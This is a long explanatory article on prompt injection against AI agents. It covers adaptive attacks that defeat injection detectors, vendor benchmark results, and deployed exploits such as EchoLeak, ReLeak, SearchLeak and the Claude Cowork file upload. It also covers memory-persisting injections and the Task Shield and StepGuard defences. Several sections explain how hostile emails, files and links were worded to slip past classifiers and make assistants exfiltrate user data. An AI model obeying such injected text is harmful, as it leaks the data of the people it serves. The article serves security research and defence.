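| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 99% | 95% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 61% | 64% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 82% | 82% | 59% |

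Prompt Guard made almost no difference to the search attack on any of the four models, and it hardly stopped the fixed attack either. Prompt Guard 2 did much better in Liu's comparison, perhaps because Liu adjusted the threshold and used several attack templates.

The 81% for Protect AI's detector with GPT-5 Mini and the 75% come from different sets of cases, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the detector helped the attacker. The detector sometimes mistook the secret the attacker was after for an attack and removed it, which made some of the attacker's goals impossible. The researchers left those goals out for this detector.

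PIGuard held up best here, yet it was one of the weakest detectors in Liu's comparison. The last column largely explains the difference. With PIGuard screening its tool outputs, the agent completed 39% of its ordinary tasks instead of 74%, so the detector was blocking a lot of harmless text along with the attacks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that such resistance would hold at a false-positive rate users could accept, and Liu's results at a rate of 1% suggest it wouldn't.

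Many of the successful texts contained nothing obviously harmful and didn't tell the agent to ignore the user. They presented the attacker's action as a routine office step, often as one the agent had to take before finishing the user's task. By trial and error, the program had found wording that also appears in real office messages. Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks either.

### A competition with over 500 attackers

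Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each of its 40 challenges paired a user's task with an attacker's goal. Participants wrote a text, which the software put into a tool's output, and then watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Shorter attacks earned more points, so people kept refining texts that already worked.

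At least one participant succeeded in every challenge, including the 29 scenarios that the search program also attempted. The program succeeded in 69% of those 29. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people tried and the program ran once. Of the three people who tried all 29, one succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

Most individual submissions failed, however. Results were published for two of the detectors. Depending on the agent's model, between 1.0% and 23.8% of submissions succeeded against Prompt Guard 2, and between 0.0% and 32.5% succeeded against Protect AI's detector. On most models, the success rate was higher with the detector than without it, probably because different people attempted each version or because they reused texts from the undefended one. These percentages therefore don't measure how much protection a detector adds, but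 people with limited information can get past it.

### Whether real attackers have these advantages

One objection is that a test with 800 tries and full feedback exaggerates the danger. A stranger who sends a malicious calendar invitation can't see the detector's score or read the agent's reasoning. Usually the stranger learns only whether the forwarded mail arrives, and repeated failures might alert the defender.

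Nasr and colleagues answer that they set out to learn whether a defence works, not how much computing power it takes to break. Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, a principle that goes back to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs. A defence may rely on attacks needing more computation than current technology can provide, as good encryption does. They don't accept a defence that an attacker could break by renting a cluster of processors for a day.

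The search also rarely needed all the tries it was allowed. Against the four detectors, the median number of tries before the first success was between 21 and 93, depending on the detector and the model. These medians leave out scenarios where the search never succeeded, so they understate the typical effort. Still, most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 tries.

An attacker can also practise without contacting the target, because three of the four detectors are free to download. The attacker could run one beside a home-made agent, refine a text over hundreds of attempts and send only the finished version. The target would receive just one invitation, so there would be no series of alarms from failed attempts.

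The objection is still partly valid, because the program and the participants both worked against a known user task. The stranger doesn't know whether the user will ask the agent to summarize the day's email or find a free half-hour with Maria, and a text refined for one request may fail on the other. The company may also use a different model, different tools or its own detector. Nasr and colleagues didn't measure how often a text prepared in private works the first time on an unfamiliar agent.

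A 94% success rate against Prompt Guard is good evidence that the detector can't stop a persistent, well-informed attacker, but it doesn't mean that 94% of the injections in an ordinary mailbox get through. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

### Anthropic's browser test

Developers now also run adaptive tests on their own products. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it published test results for Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets the model read pages, click buttons and fill in forms. The attacker was an internal program that tries and combines injection techniques already known to work, with 100 attempts in each test environment.

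| Model | Model alone | With the old safeguards | With the new safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The first column reflects the model's own training, in which Anthropic shows the model injections in simulated web pages and rewards it for refusing them. The old safeguards from the extension's original launch added very little protection for Opus 4.5. The new ones reduced successful attacks by 80% to 86% on all four models.

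That improvement can't be attributed to better detection alone, because Anthropic improved two of its safeguards and reports only their combined effect. One is a set of classifiers that scan all untrusted content entering the context for hidden text, doctored images and deceptive buttons. The other is an intervention that guides the model's behaviour after a classifier flags something. Results could have improved even if the classifiers caught no more attacks than before, provided the model responded better to their warnings.

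The percentages are success rates per attempt. At 1.4%, an attacker with 100 tries in each environment would succeed an average of 1.4 times per environment. The published average is compatible with the attacker compromising anywhere from fewer than two in a hundred environments, if the successes are as concentrated as possible, to all of them, if the successes are evenly spread.

The attacker also relied on techniques that Anthropic already knew, which made it weaker in that respect than the search by Nasr and colleagues. Anthropic acknowledges that human researchers consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems do, and it calls a 1% success rate a meaningful risk.

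### Success rates after many attempts

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, measured how often attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded as attempts accumulated. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100.

If the attempts had been independent, a 4.7% chance of success on one attempt would have risen to 38% after ten attempts and over 99% after 100. The actual figures were lower, presumably because some scenarios are much harder to break than others and withstood all 100 attempts. Even so, someone who saw only the 4.7% figure would have badly underestimated how often a patient attacker succeeds.

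Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on single attempts and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. It cites these figures as evidence of how strong its model-level defences are, a term that covers training, system prompts, classifiers, and probes that read the model's internal activity. Anthropic doesn't specify which of these were active in the test, so the figures could describe the trained model alone or the model combined with some of the other defences. They don't cover limits on what the agent can reach, such as egress controls. Anthropic concludes that model-level defences will never be fully effective and can't be relied on alone.

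Anthropic also tested injection for the system card of Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the results on another Gray Swan benchmark, which concentrates on indirect injection. An attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases. The other models' rates within 15 attempts were:

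| Model | Developer | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

The benchmark comes from an outside company, but Anthropic chose to publish the comparison, and its own models take the first four places. The single-attempt rates of 0.5% for Opus 4.8 and 0.1% for the older Opus 4.7 come from different benchmarks, so they don't show that the newer model was less secure.

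In December 2026, Gray Swan itself published a comparison that included Google's Gemini 4 models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, the two best results, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the worst result, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Nvidia and Moonshot results matter to companies that run an open model on their own machines, where the developer's extra safeguards may be missing.

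Gray Swan ran this test itself rather than as a public competition. It says it pays for its public evaluations and controls the findings. It also works with developers, and built twelve of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia, although Nvidia's model came last on injection. Opus 5's earlier result of 2.0% would have ranked ahead of both Gemini models, so the December tests probably used different attacks or a different selection of models. The two rankings therefore shouldn't be combined.

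### The same model in different settings

A model's resistance also depends on what the agent is doing. According to VentureBeat's analysis of Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment produced no successes, even without safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its screen with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

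The safeguards made a large difference in Anthropic's browser test but a modest one here. The tests differ in too many ways to say why. One difference is that the browser figures count individual attempts, while the 57.1% is the chance that at least one of up to 200 attempts works. A small reduction in the success rate per attempt can largely disappear over that many tries.

In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 included a coding test with Shade, an adaptive attack tool from Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports that 7.03% of single attempts succeeded with the model's reasoning turned on, and 2.09% with safeguards added. Anthropic also had professional attackers target the model in 129 web environments kept out of its training. VentureBeat's headline puts the browser hijacking rate at 31% before safeguards engaged.

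Two months later, no browser attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, according to the system card results reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This result applies to the model in Anthropic's own software. It's a striking improvement, but 129 scenarios are too few to establish that the true success rate is zero. Even if they were a random sample of attacks, a true rate of about 2% would produce no successes in 129 scenarios roughly one time in fourteen. Attackers also keep looking for techniques that weren't in the sample.

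### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI tests its models with an attacker it trained for the purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the attacker as a language model that learned to find weaknesses through self-play, in which an attacking model and its opponents improve by competing against each other.

In OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, GPT-Red succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The rates for two other versions, Terra and Luna, were 3.32% and 2.94%. Direct attacks on Sol succeeded only about 0.05% of the time, so text from tools was still much more dangerous.

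OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%. The attack success rate therefore fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

However, OpenAI also used this kind of automated attacker to train Astra. A model trained against GPT-Red should do well against it, much as PIGuard did well on texts that resembled its training data. For its fixed jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in training, which is a good check for this effect. OpenAI doesn't mention doing the same in its account of the injection test.

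Sol failed 3.77% of the time in OpenAI's test and 20.0% of the time in Gray Swan's, which shows how much the attacker matters. Both figures may be accurate, because OpenAI counted single attempts by GPT-Red and Gray Swan allowed 15 attempts with other attacks. TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages apply to its own test environments and don't measure the probability of a breach in normal use.

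### What each figure measures

The next table shows who ran each test and which part of the system it covers. Where a row has two results, the second is with the developer's safeguards in place.

| System | Attacker's budget | Attack success | Part measured | Who ran or published the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Prompt Guard | Up to 800 tries | 94% of scenarios | Model and detector together | Nasr and colleagues |
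| Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser | 100 tries per environment | 8.0% of attempts; 1.4% | Model; model with classifiers and intervention | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen | 200 tries | 78.6%; 57.1% | Model; model with safeguards | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 tries | 5–6% | Model layer, possibly with classifiers | Anthropic, on Gray Swan's benchmark |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in coding | One try | 7.03%; 2.09% | Model; model with safeguards | Anthropic, with Gray Swan's tool |
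| Claude Opus 5 | 15 tries | 2.0% | Model | Published by Anthropic, on Gray Swan's benchmark |
| Claude Opus 5 in a browser | 129 scenarios | 0% | Agent in Anthropic's software | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | Average over single attempts | 0.21% | Model | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15 tries | 2.3% | Model | Gray Swan |

None of these figures is a detector's miss rate. A company that buys a separate filter and attaches it to another model can't expect Anthropic's 1.4%, because much of that result comes from Claude's training and how Claude responds to a warning.

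The table also has no column for false alarms, so a buyer would need the number of ordinary tasks completed as well.

### Automated attackers that repeat themselves

An adaptive test can still overstate security if the attacker keeps reusing one idea. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282.

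The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods that neither had been trained on. The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection did worse in three of the four setups. In its worst test, the attacker hijacked it in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy, though the sample is small.

They attribute this at least partly to repetition. Once a program finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it on other tasks. Both programs have checks meant to enforce variety, but these compare only wording, so a program can pass them by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. A developer who reports thousands of attacks may therefore have tested only a handful of techniques.

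The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and rewards the attacking program for finding a new one. It also trains the agent to check before each action whether that action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their texts over around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. The test was hard because the researchers chose tasks where simple attacks already worked on the unprotected model.

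Under one of the attacks, Prompt Guard blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE. But it discarded every email or document it flagged, including the information the agent needed, and the agent completed the user's task only 16.19% of the time.

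## Cases from deployed products

Benchmarks use invented mailboxes and companies, so a high success rate there doesn't prove that an attack would work on a product in daily use. Since early 2025, security researchers have shown that some attacks do work on such products. Many of the best-documented cases concern Microsoft's Copilot assistants, though this may be only because more researchers have examined them.

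### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's data. When an employee asks a question, software searches their mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats and adds relevant passages to the model's context. Outsiders can't use a company's Copilot, but they can email the company's employees, and Copilot may retrieve those emails.

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Security extracted data by this route. The attack required no click from the victim, who only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the attacker's email. As in the calendar example, the hostile text entered the context after the user's harmless message.

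Microsoft calls such attacks cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA), and its XPIA classifiers should have stopped the email before it reached the model. According to Ravia, the researchers got past the classifiers by addressing the instructions to the employee who received the email and never mentioning AI, assistants or Copilot. OpenAI's example email was suspicious because it mentioned an AI assistant, but EchoLeak shows that an attacker can control the model without such a mention.

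This account of the classifier comes from people outside Microsoft, who could see that Copilot obeyed the email but presumably couldn't see how the classifier scored it. In the one-sentence description quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, Microsoft calls the flaw "AI command injection" and doesn't mention a classifier.

The researchers still had to get the data out. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but it missed some less common ways of writing links and images. A second control limited the user's browser to loading images from an approved list of sites. That list included Microsoft's own services, and one Teams address would fetch content from any server. The model put the stolen data into the address of an image, the browser requested the image from Teams, and Teams passed the request to the attacker's server.

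An attacker also can't know what the victim will ask Copilot, which is one reason success in adaptive tests may not carry over to real products. The researchers dealt with this by sending one long email with sections on common office topics, such as staff induction and leave, and repeating the instructions in each. Retrieval software often splits a long text into passages and picks those closest in meaning to the question, so each extra topic gave the email another chance of being retrieved. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved it for questions on various subjects, but gives no success rate.

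Anything in Copilot's context could have leaked, including the chat history and any files or emails it had retrieved. The email also kept Copilot from citing it as a source, so the user would have had little reason to suspect it.

*EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, dates the flaw's discovery to January 2025, the first partial fixes to April and the full fix to May. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It listed the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Ravia says that before the fix, no setting available to a company's administrators would have prevented the attack.

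Ravia argues that a detector should look for what he calls an LLM scope violation, in which text from outside the company directs the model to data from inside it. Such a detector would have to know where each text came from. But an outside accountant who asks for the March invoices is also requesting internal data, so the rule would need exceptions. Aim developed a commercial guardrail based on this idea, but Ravia gives no error rates for it.

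### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026, the same team, by then part of Cato Networks, reported three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. As before, the attacker sent an email, and Copilot read it while handling an ordinary request. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft's XPIA protections failed to prevent the attacks.

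The researchers used AI agents to write and test hostile prompts, so this was an adaptive attack on a live product. According to Cato's report, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, Copilot rejected a direct instruction but obeyed one "presented as a routine business requirement". The search program that Nasr and colleagues ran on AgentDojo produced the same kind of wording, which makes it less likely that Nasr and colleagues' result depended on a quirk of a simulated office.

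Microsoft had tightened its controls on images since EchoLeak, and the team found three other ways to get data out:

- Copilot put the data into an image address, and Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched the image from the attacker's server.
- Copilot created a document containing a link with the data in it, and a Microsoft background service opened the link while processing the file. This worked with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files.
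- Copilot ran Python code that sent the data out directly, from an environment that was meant to have no outside network access.

Each method worked on its own, and the researchers didn't demonstrate all three together. The methods could have exposed any email, document or financial record that the employee had permission to see. According to Cato's timeline, Microsoft patched the code environment on 17 September 2026, the document route on 11 November and the image route on 15 November.

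Microsoft gave each route for getting data out its own vulnerability number, but all three attacks relied on Copilot following instructions in an email. Blocking Bing's image requests doesn't help the classifier recognise the next malicious email. Cato concludes that Microsoft has made too little progress since EchoLeak, though Cato sells AI security products and so has an interest in that conclusion. A few successes by an expert team show that the classifier still misses some attacks, but not whether it stops more than it did in 2025.

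### Agents that start when an email arrives

Companies can use Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build agents that start a session when an email arrives. No user types anything, so the email, which may come from a stranger, is the first message. An input filter could examine it if the product treats emails as input.

Researchers at the security company Zenity used email to attack agents they had built in Copilot Studio. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* warns that a hijacked agent can misuse everything its owner has connected to it. It advises companies not to let just anyone start an agent. It says the consulting firm McKinsey had a customer-service agent that anyone could start by sending it an email.

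Microsoft rated the flaw critical and issued a fix within two months. Zenity says its original attacks then stopped working, in an account published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Microsoft didn't explain the fix, but Zenity's tests suggested that it was mainly an injection classifier that had learned to block those particular texts. If so, an attacker might get past it by rewording the email, just as reworded attacks can get past a filter that scores well on a fixed benchmark. Zenity considers the agents still vulnerable for that reason.

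Microsoft later registered another Copilot Studio flaw. The entry in MITRE's public catalogue, *CVE-2026-21520*, classifies the flaw as command injection and states that an attacker without an account could view sensitive information over a network. Such entries identify a flaw and its severity but don't give the sequence of events that would show whether a filter failed.

### Attacks that start with a link

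The Cloud Security Alliance's *Reprompt* describes an attack on Copilot that needed only one click. Clicking a link started an exchange between Copilot and the attacker's server, without the victim typing a prompt. The server sent all its commands after the first prompt. Through them, the attacker could ask where the user lived, what holidays they had planned or which files they had opened that day.

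The first prompt didn't show what data the attacker wanted, because the attacker hadn't asked for it yet. A filter might still have flagged it, since the prompt had to connect Copilot to the server somehow. But a filter that checked only the first prompt and let it through would have missed every later command. Microsoft has since patched the flaw.

Varonis, a data-security company, found an attack called SearchLeak in which a link carried the instructions. Clicking the link opened Copilot's search page, and Copilot treated part of the web address as a request. Copilot then searched the victim's mailbox and put an email's subject line into an image address, which the browser requested through Bing. Subject lines can be sensitive because some services put login codes in them.

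The browser requested the image while Copilot was still writing its answer, so a check that waited for the complete answer would have come too late. Similarly, a parallel guardrail in OpenAI's software kit can trip after the agent has sent an email. The Next Web points out that common security tools wouldn't have helped either, since the link led to a genuine Microsoft address and the image request went to a site the browser trusted. Microsoft has fixed the flaw.

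### The file that made Claude Cowork upload data

Claude Cowork runs on the user's computer and works on files in a folder the user chooses. Anthropic runs the agent's code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only that folder and approved internet addresses. According to Anthropic, an outside researcher showed that a file could still be used to get data out of the virtual machine.

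The attack required a malicious file to be in the user's folder. The file contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. When Claude read the file during its work, it followed the instructions, opened other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to that account. The user's request was harmless, and the hostile text arrived later in a file the user had given the agent permission to open.

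A proxy checked where the upload was going and let it through because the destination was an Anthropic address, which Cowork can't work without. The proxy had no rule about whose account would receive the files. Anthropic concludes that approving an address also approves everything a program can do there, including uploads to strangers' accounts.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy inside the virtual machine. It accepts requests to Anthropic only if they carry the session's temporary token, so it rejects any key an attacker supplies. The check has to run on the user's side because a request from Cowork looks the same to Anthropic's servers as a request from any other customer.

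Anthropic says its model-level defences couldn't have helped because there was nothing unusual to catch. That is hard to accept in this case, because a document with hidden instructions and somebody else's access key is unusual. The upload may have looked ordinary, but a detector that received the document's text might have flagged it. Anthropic doesn't report having run one on the file.

### The same outcome from the user's own message

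The claim is more convincing for an internal exercise that Anthropic held in February 2026. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code. Most of the prompt described an ordinary task, but one setup step was to read a file of cloud login credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs.

An input filter would have been positioned to catch this attack, because all of it was in the user's first message. Anthropic explains that its model-level defences check an action against what the user seems to want, and in this case the user had asked for the theft. The company adds that a human contractor would have carried out the same instructions.

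A filter that flagged every request to send credentials elsewhere, whoever made it, would often interrupt developers who were moving credentials for legitimate reasons, such as setting up a new server. Anthropic argues that only limits on what the agent can read and where it can send data would have stopped this attack reliably.

The 25 runs all used the same prompt, so they show that this prompt worked almost every time. They don't measure how often employees fall for such emails or how often Claude would obey other prompts of this kind.

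### Injections that outlast a session

In all these cases, the attack could end with the session, but it can continue if the agent saves the attacker's instructions somewhere the harness reads at the start of each new session. Anthropic lists several such places, including the product's memory, project instruction files, folders the user has shared with the agent, and files where scheduled agents record their progress.

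A detector that screens tool outputs can catch hostile text when the agent first reads it. If the agent saves a note from that text, the detector won't examine the note in later sessions unless the developer also screens saved material. Anthropic expects that checks at the start of a session will need to become more common.

Once a filter misses a stored injection, the attacker gets a new attempt in every later session without sending anything else, so there is no series of alarms to notice.

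Varonis demonstrated this kind of persistence in the consumer version of Microsoft's Copilot and named the attack CoSnitch. According to the United Nations University (UNU), a web page could contain hidden text that Copilot read when the user asked for a summary. Copilot then saved the attacker's instructions in its memory of that user, where they remained even after the user changed passwords, signed out or switched devices. The instructions could influence later answers, suppress information or make a real security warning seem harmless.

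Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*, Microsoft made the fix on its servers. But UNU says users can reliably remove planted directives only by reviewing and resetting Copilot's memory themselves, which most never do. The patch may therefore have stopped new directives without removing old ones.

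Project files can do harm before the model reads them. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks that took effect before the user had agreed to trust a project. In the simplest, a developer downloaded a project whose settings included a command for Claude Code to run at startup. Claude Code read those settings before asking whether the developer trusted the folder, so the command ran immediately. An injection detector would not have helped, because the attack used ordinary program settings and didn't need to mislead the model. Claude Code now waits for the user's consent before reading a project's settings.

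Discussing an attack can put it where an agent will find it. After the February exercise, Anthropic's staff posted the working prompt in Slack, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The staff added a distinctive string of characters to the conversation so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### Demonstrations and victims

Researchers or company staff carried out all of these attacks, and none has a publicly known victim. The strongest assurance is for EchoLeak, where Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. The Next Web reports only that Microsoft had no evidence of malicious use of SearchLeak, and Cato said it was not aware of any customers harmed through ReLeak.

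Victims could be hard to identify. EchoLeak kept the attacker's email out of Copilot's list of sources, and the Cowork upload went to an address that the product routinely uses. As Anthropic has pointed out, the log of a successful theft may show only a permitted call. Attackers also had time to use these flaws, because EchoLeak remained at least partly open for about four months after its discovery, and CoSnitch for about eight months after Varonis reported it.

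Still, it would be wrong to assume that many hidden thefts have occurred. Sophos, a security company with a commercial reason to stress the danger, concedes in an SC Media article that the best-known examples are research demonstrations and that no widely known disaster has yet happened at a large company.

One successful attack disproves a claim that a filter stops every injection, and a detailed account can identify which check failed. But published cases can't be used to calculate a filter's true positive rate, because they cover only attacks the filter missed and don't include how many real attacks it stopped. Ravia also doesn't say how many emails the team tried before one got past Microsoft's classifier, and researchers rarely publish reports on products they failed to break.

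### Counts of injections on public web pages

In April 2026, Google published a study of how often people outside laboratories try indirect injection. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month, for phrases typical of known injections. It then used its Gemini model to assess the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether the passage fitted the rest of the page. Finally, people reviewed the results.

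Most of the initial matches were harmless, because research papers, teaching material and security articles quote injections in order to explain them.

Many of the real injections were pranks, such as hidden text that told AI assistants to change their tone. Some businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over competitors. Other sites tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by sending them to a page that never finished loading. A few website owners only wanted AI summaries to include useful context. Their instructions would be hard for any detector to classify, because they come from a third party but following them might help the user.

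Google found a small number of attempts to steal data and some commands meant to delete the files on a user's computer. Most looked like experiments or pranks by individual website owners. Google thought the deletion command it examined was unlikely to work, and it saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Two data points three months apart are weak evidence of a lasting trend, though at that pace the number would triple in a year. Google gives the increase without the underlying counts, so the number could have gone from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of each month's archive. An archive that grew from two billion pages to three would contain 50% more injections even if the share of pages with injections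 stayed the same.

The search method also affects the finding that attacks were unsophisticated. Google looked for text such as orders to ignore instructions and passages addressed to an AI. The EchoLeak email didn't mention AI, so the search could have missed similar text on a web page. Google acknowledges that its method can miss uncommon wording. The archive also leaves out most social media, which Google plans to study separately, and a crawl of public websites can't include private emails, calendar invitations or shared files.

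## Experiments with checks on actions and limits on what an agent can do

A hostile calendar entry does no harm until the agent acts on it, so a defence can also work at that point. Some defences check whether each step the agent takes still serves the user's task, and several vendors already let developers attach checks to tool calls. Others limit which tools the agent can use or where it can send data, which reduces the damage from an undetected attack.

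### Task Shield

Jia, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Task Shield*, stopped asking whether a text looks harmful and asked whether each instruction helps with what the user wanted. (This is Feiran Jia, not the Jia who worked on AlignSentinel.) Their defence uses a second language model alongside the agent's own:

1. When the user's message arrives, the shield lists the instructions in it, such as "summarise today's email" and "book half an hour with Maria".
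2. When the agent proposes a tool call, the shield scores the call against each of the user's instructions. A score of 1 means that the call contributes directly, 0 means that it contributes nothing, and values in between are for useful intermediate steps.
3. The shield adds up the scores. In the paper's notation, S(e) = Σ s(e, t), where e is the instruction under test and t runs over the user's instructions. If S(e) is 0, the shield blocks the call, names the instruction that failed and reminds the agent of the user's task, so that the agent can try again.
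4. When a tool returns text, the shield scores any instructions in that text the same way. The agent still receives the original output, but with a warning attached if something scored 0.

The paper's worked example also involves a calendar. A user asks for a summary of one day's appointments, and the call that looks them up scores 0.9. The calendar contains an instruction to email some text to a stranger, which scores 0.0.

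Jia and colleagues tested the shield on AgentDojo with three fixed attacks. The table shows the results for the strongest attack, with GPT-4o as the agent.

| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Ordinary detector | 41.2% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Repeating the user's request | 84.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
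| Tool filter | 72.2% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| Task Shield | 73.2% | 69.8% | 2.1% |

The shield let through fewer attacks than the detector. With it, the agent completed slightly more user tasks overall than with no defence, though the difference was only four tasks out of 97. The shield requires extra calls to a language model for every response from the agent and every tool output. A developer could make fewer of these calls by checking only one side. On AgentDojo's simulated chat service, with the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 57.1% of attacks succeeded without a defence. Checking only the agent's tool calls reduced this to 7.6%, checking only tool outputs to 4.8%, and checking both to 1.0%.

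The rule in step 3 is lenient. The shield blocks a call only if its total is exactly 0, so a call that scores 0.1 against one of the user's requests goes ahead. An attacker who presents the hostile action as a necessary step in the user's task, as many did in the adaptive tests by Nasr and colleagues, could easily get a small positive score. A vague request such as "complete my to-do list" also causes trouble, because every item on the list contributes to the task, including one that a stranger has added.

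The shield's model also reads the hostile text, so an injection might mislead the shield as well as the agent. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring may fail if someone deliberately probes it, but their three attacks didn't adapt to the shield. In most cases, an adaptive attacker got past MELON, another defence that judges tool calls by their connection to the user's task.

### StepGuard

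Task Shield scores one instruction at a time, using the conversation as context. A trajectory monitor judges the sequence of the agent's steps, which should help when an attack becomes visible only over several steps. For *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to make this judgement before each tool call.

StepGuard receives the user's request, the tool descriptions, all earlier actions with their results, and the action the agent now proposes. It returns one verdict on whether the proposed action is safe and another on whether the context contains a risk such as an injection. The verdicts can differ. In the calendar example, the stranger's entry stays in the context for the rest of the session, but booking the meeting with Maria is still safe.

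Real hijacked sessions are rare, so Zheng and colleagues had language models write training sessions in groups of four. The first session in each group contains one unsafe step. Two others are identical up to that step, but then the agent either refuses or notices the risk and finishes the task another way. The fourth uses the same tools for an ordinary purpose. A monitor can't do well on such a group by flagging every use of a particular tool or every session that contains hostile text.

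After a first round of training, the monitor classified too many safe examples as unsafe. It was correct on 91.1% of unsafe examples but only 69.3% of safe ones. A second round gave extra weight to whichever kind had the lower accuracy, which raised accuracy on safe examples to 78.4% but lowered it on unsafe ones to 86.4%. The finished monitor still misclassified more than a fifth of the safe examples. The test covers other dangers besides injection.

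StepGuard did better in live tests on injection. On AgentDojo, it reduced the attack success rate from 25.1% to 1.2%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On AgentDyn, where tasks are longer and more complex, the rate fell only from 21.2% to 9.3%, and task completion fell from 73.3% to 66.7%. The paper's summary averages the two benchmarks and reports 77.3% fewer successful attacks and a 2.8-point drop in usefulness. Companies whose agents do long, complex jobs are likely to see results closer to those on AgentDyn.

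Each StepGuard check took about 0.6 seconds. That added 2.5 seconds to an average AgentDojo task, or 7% of the total time. An agent that makes 200 tool calls would spend about two minutes waiting for the checks.

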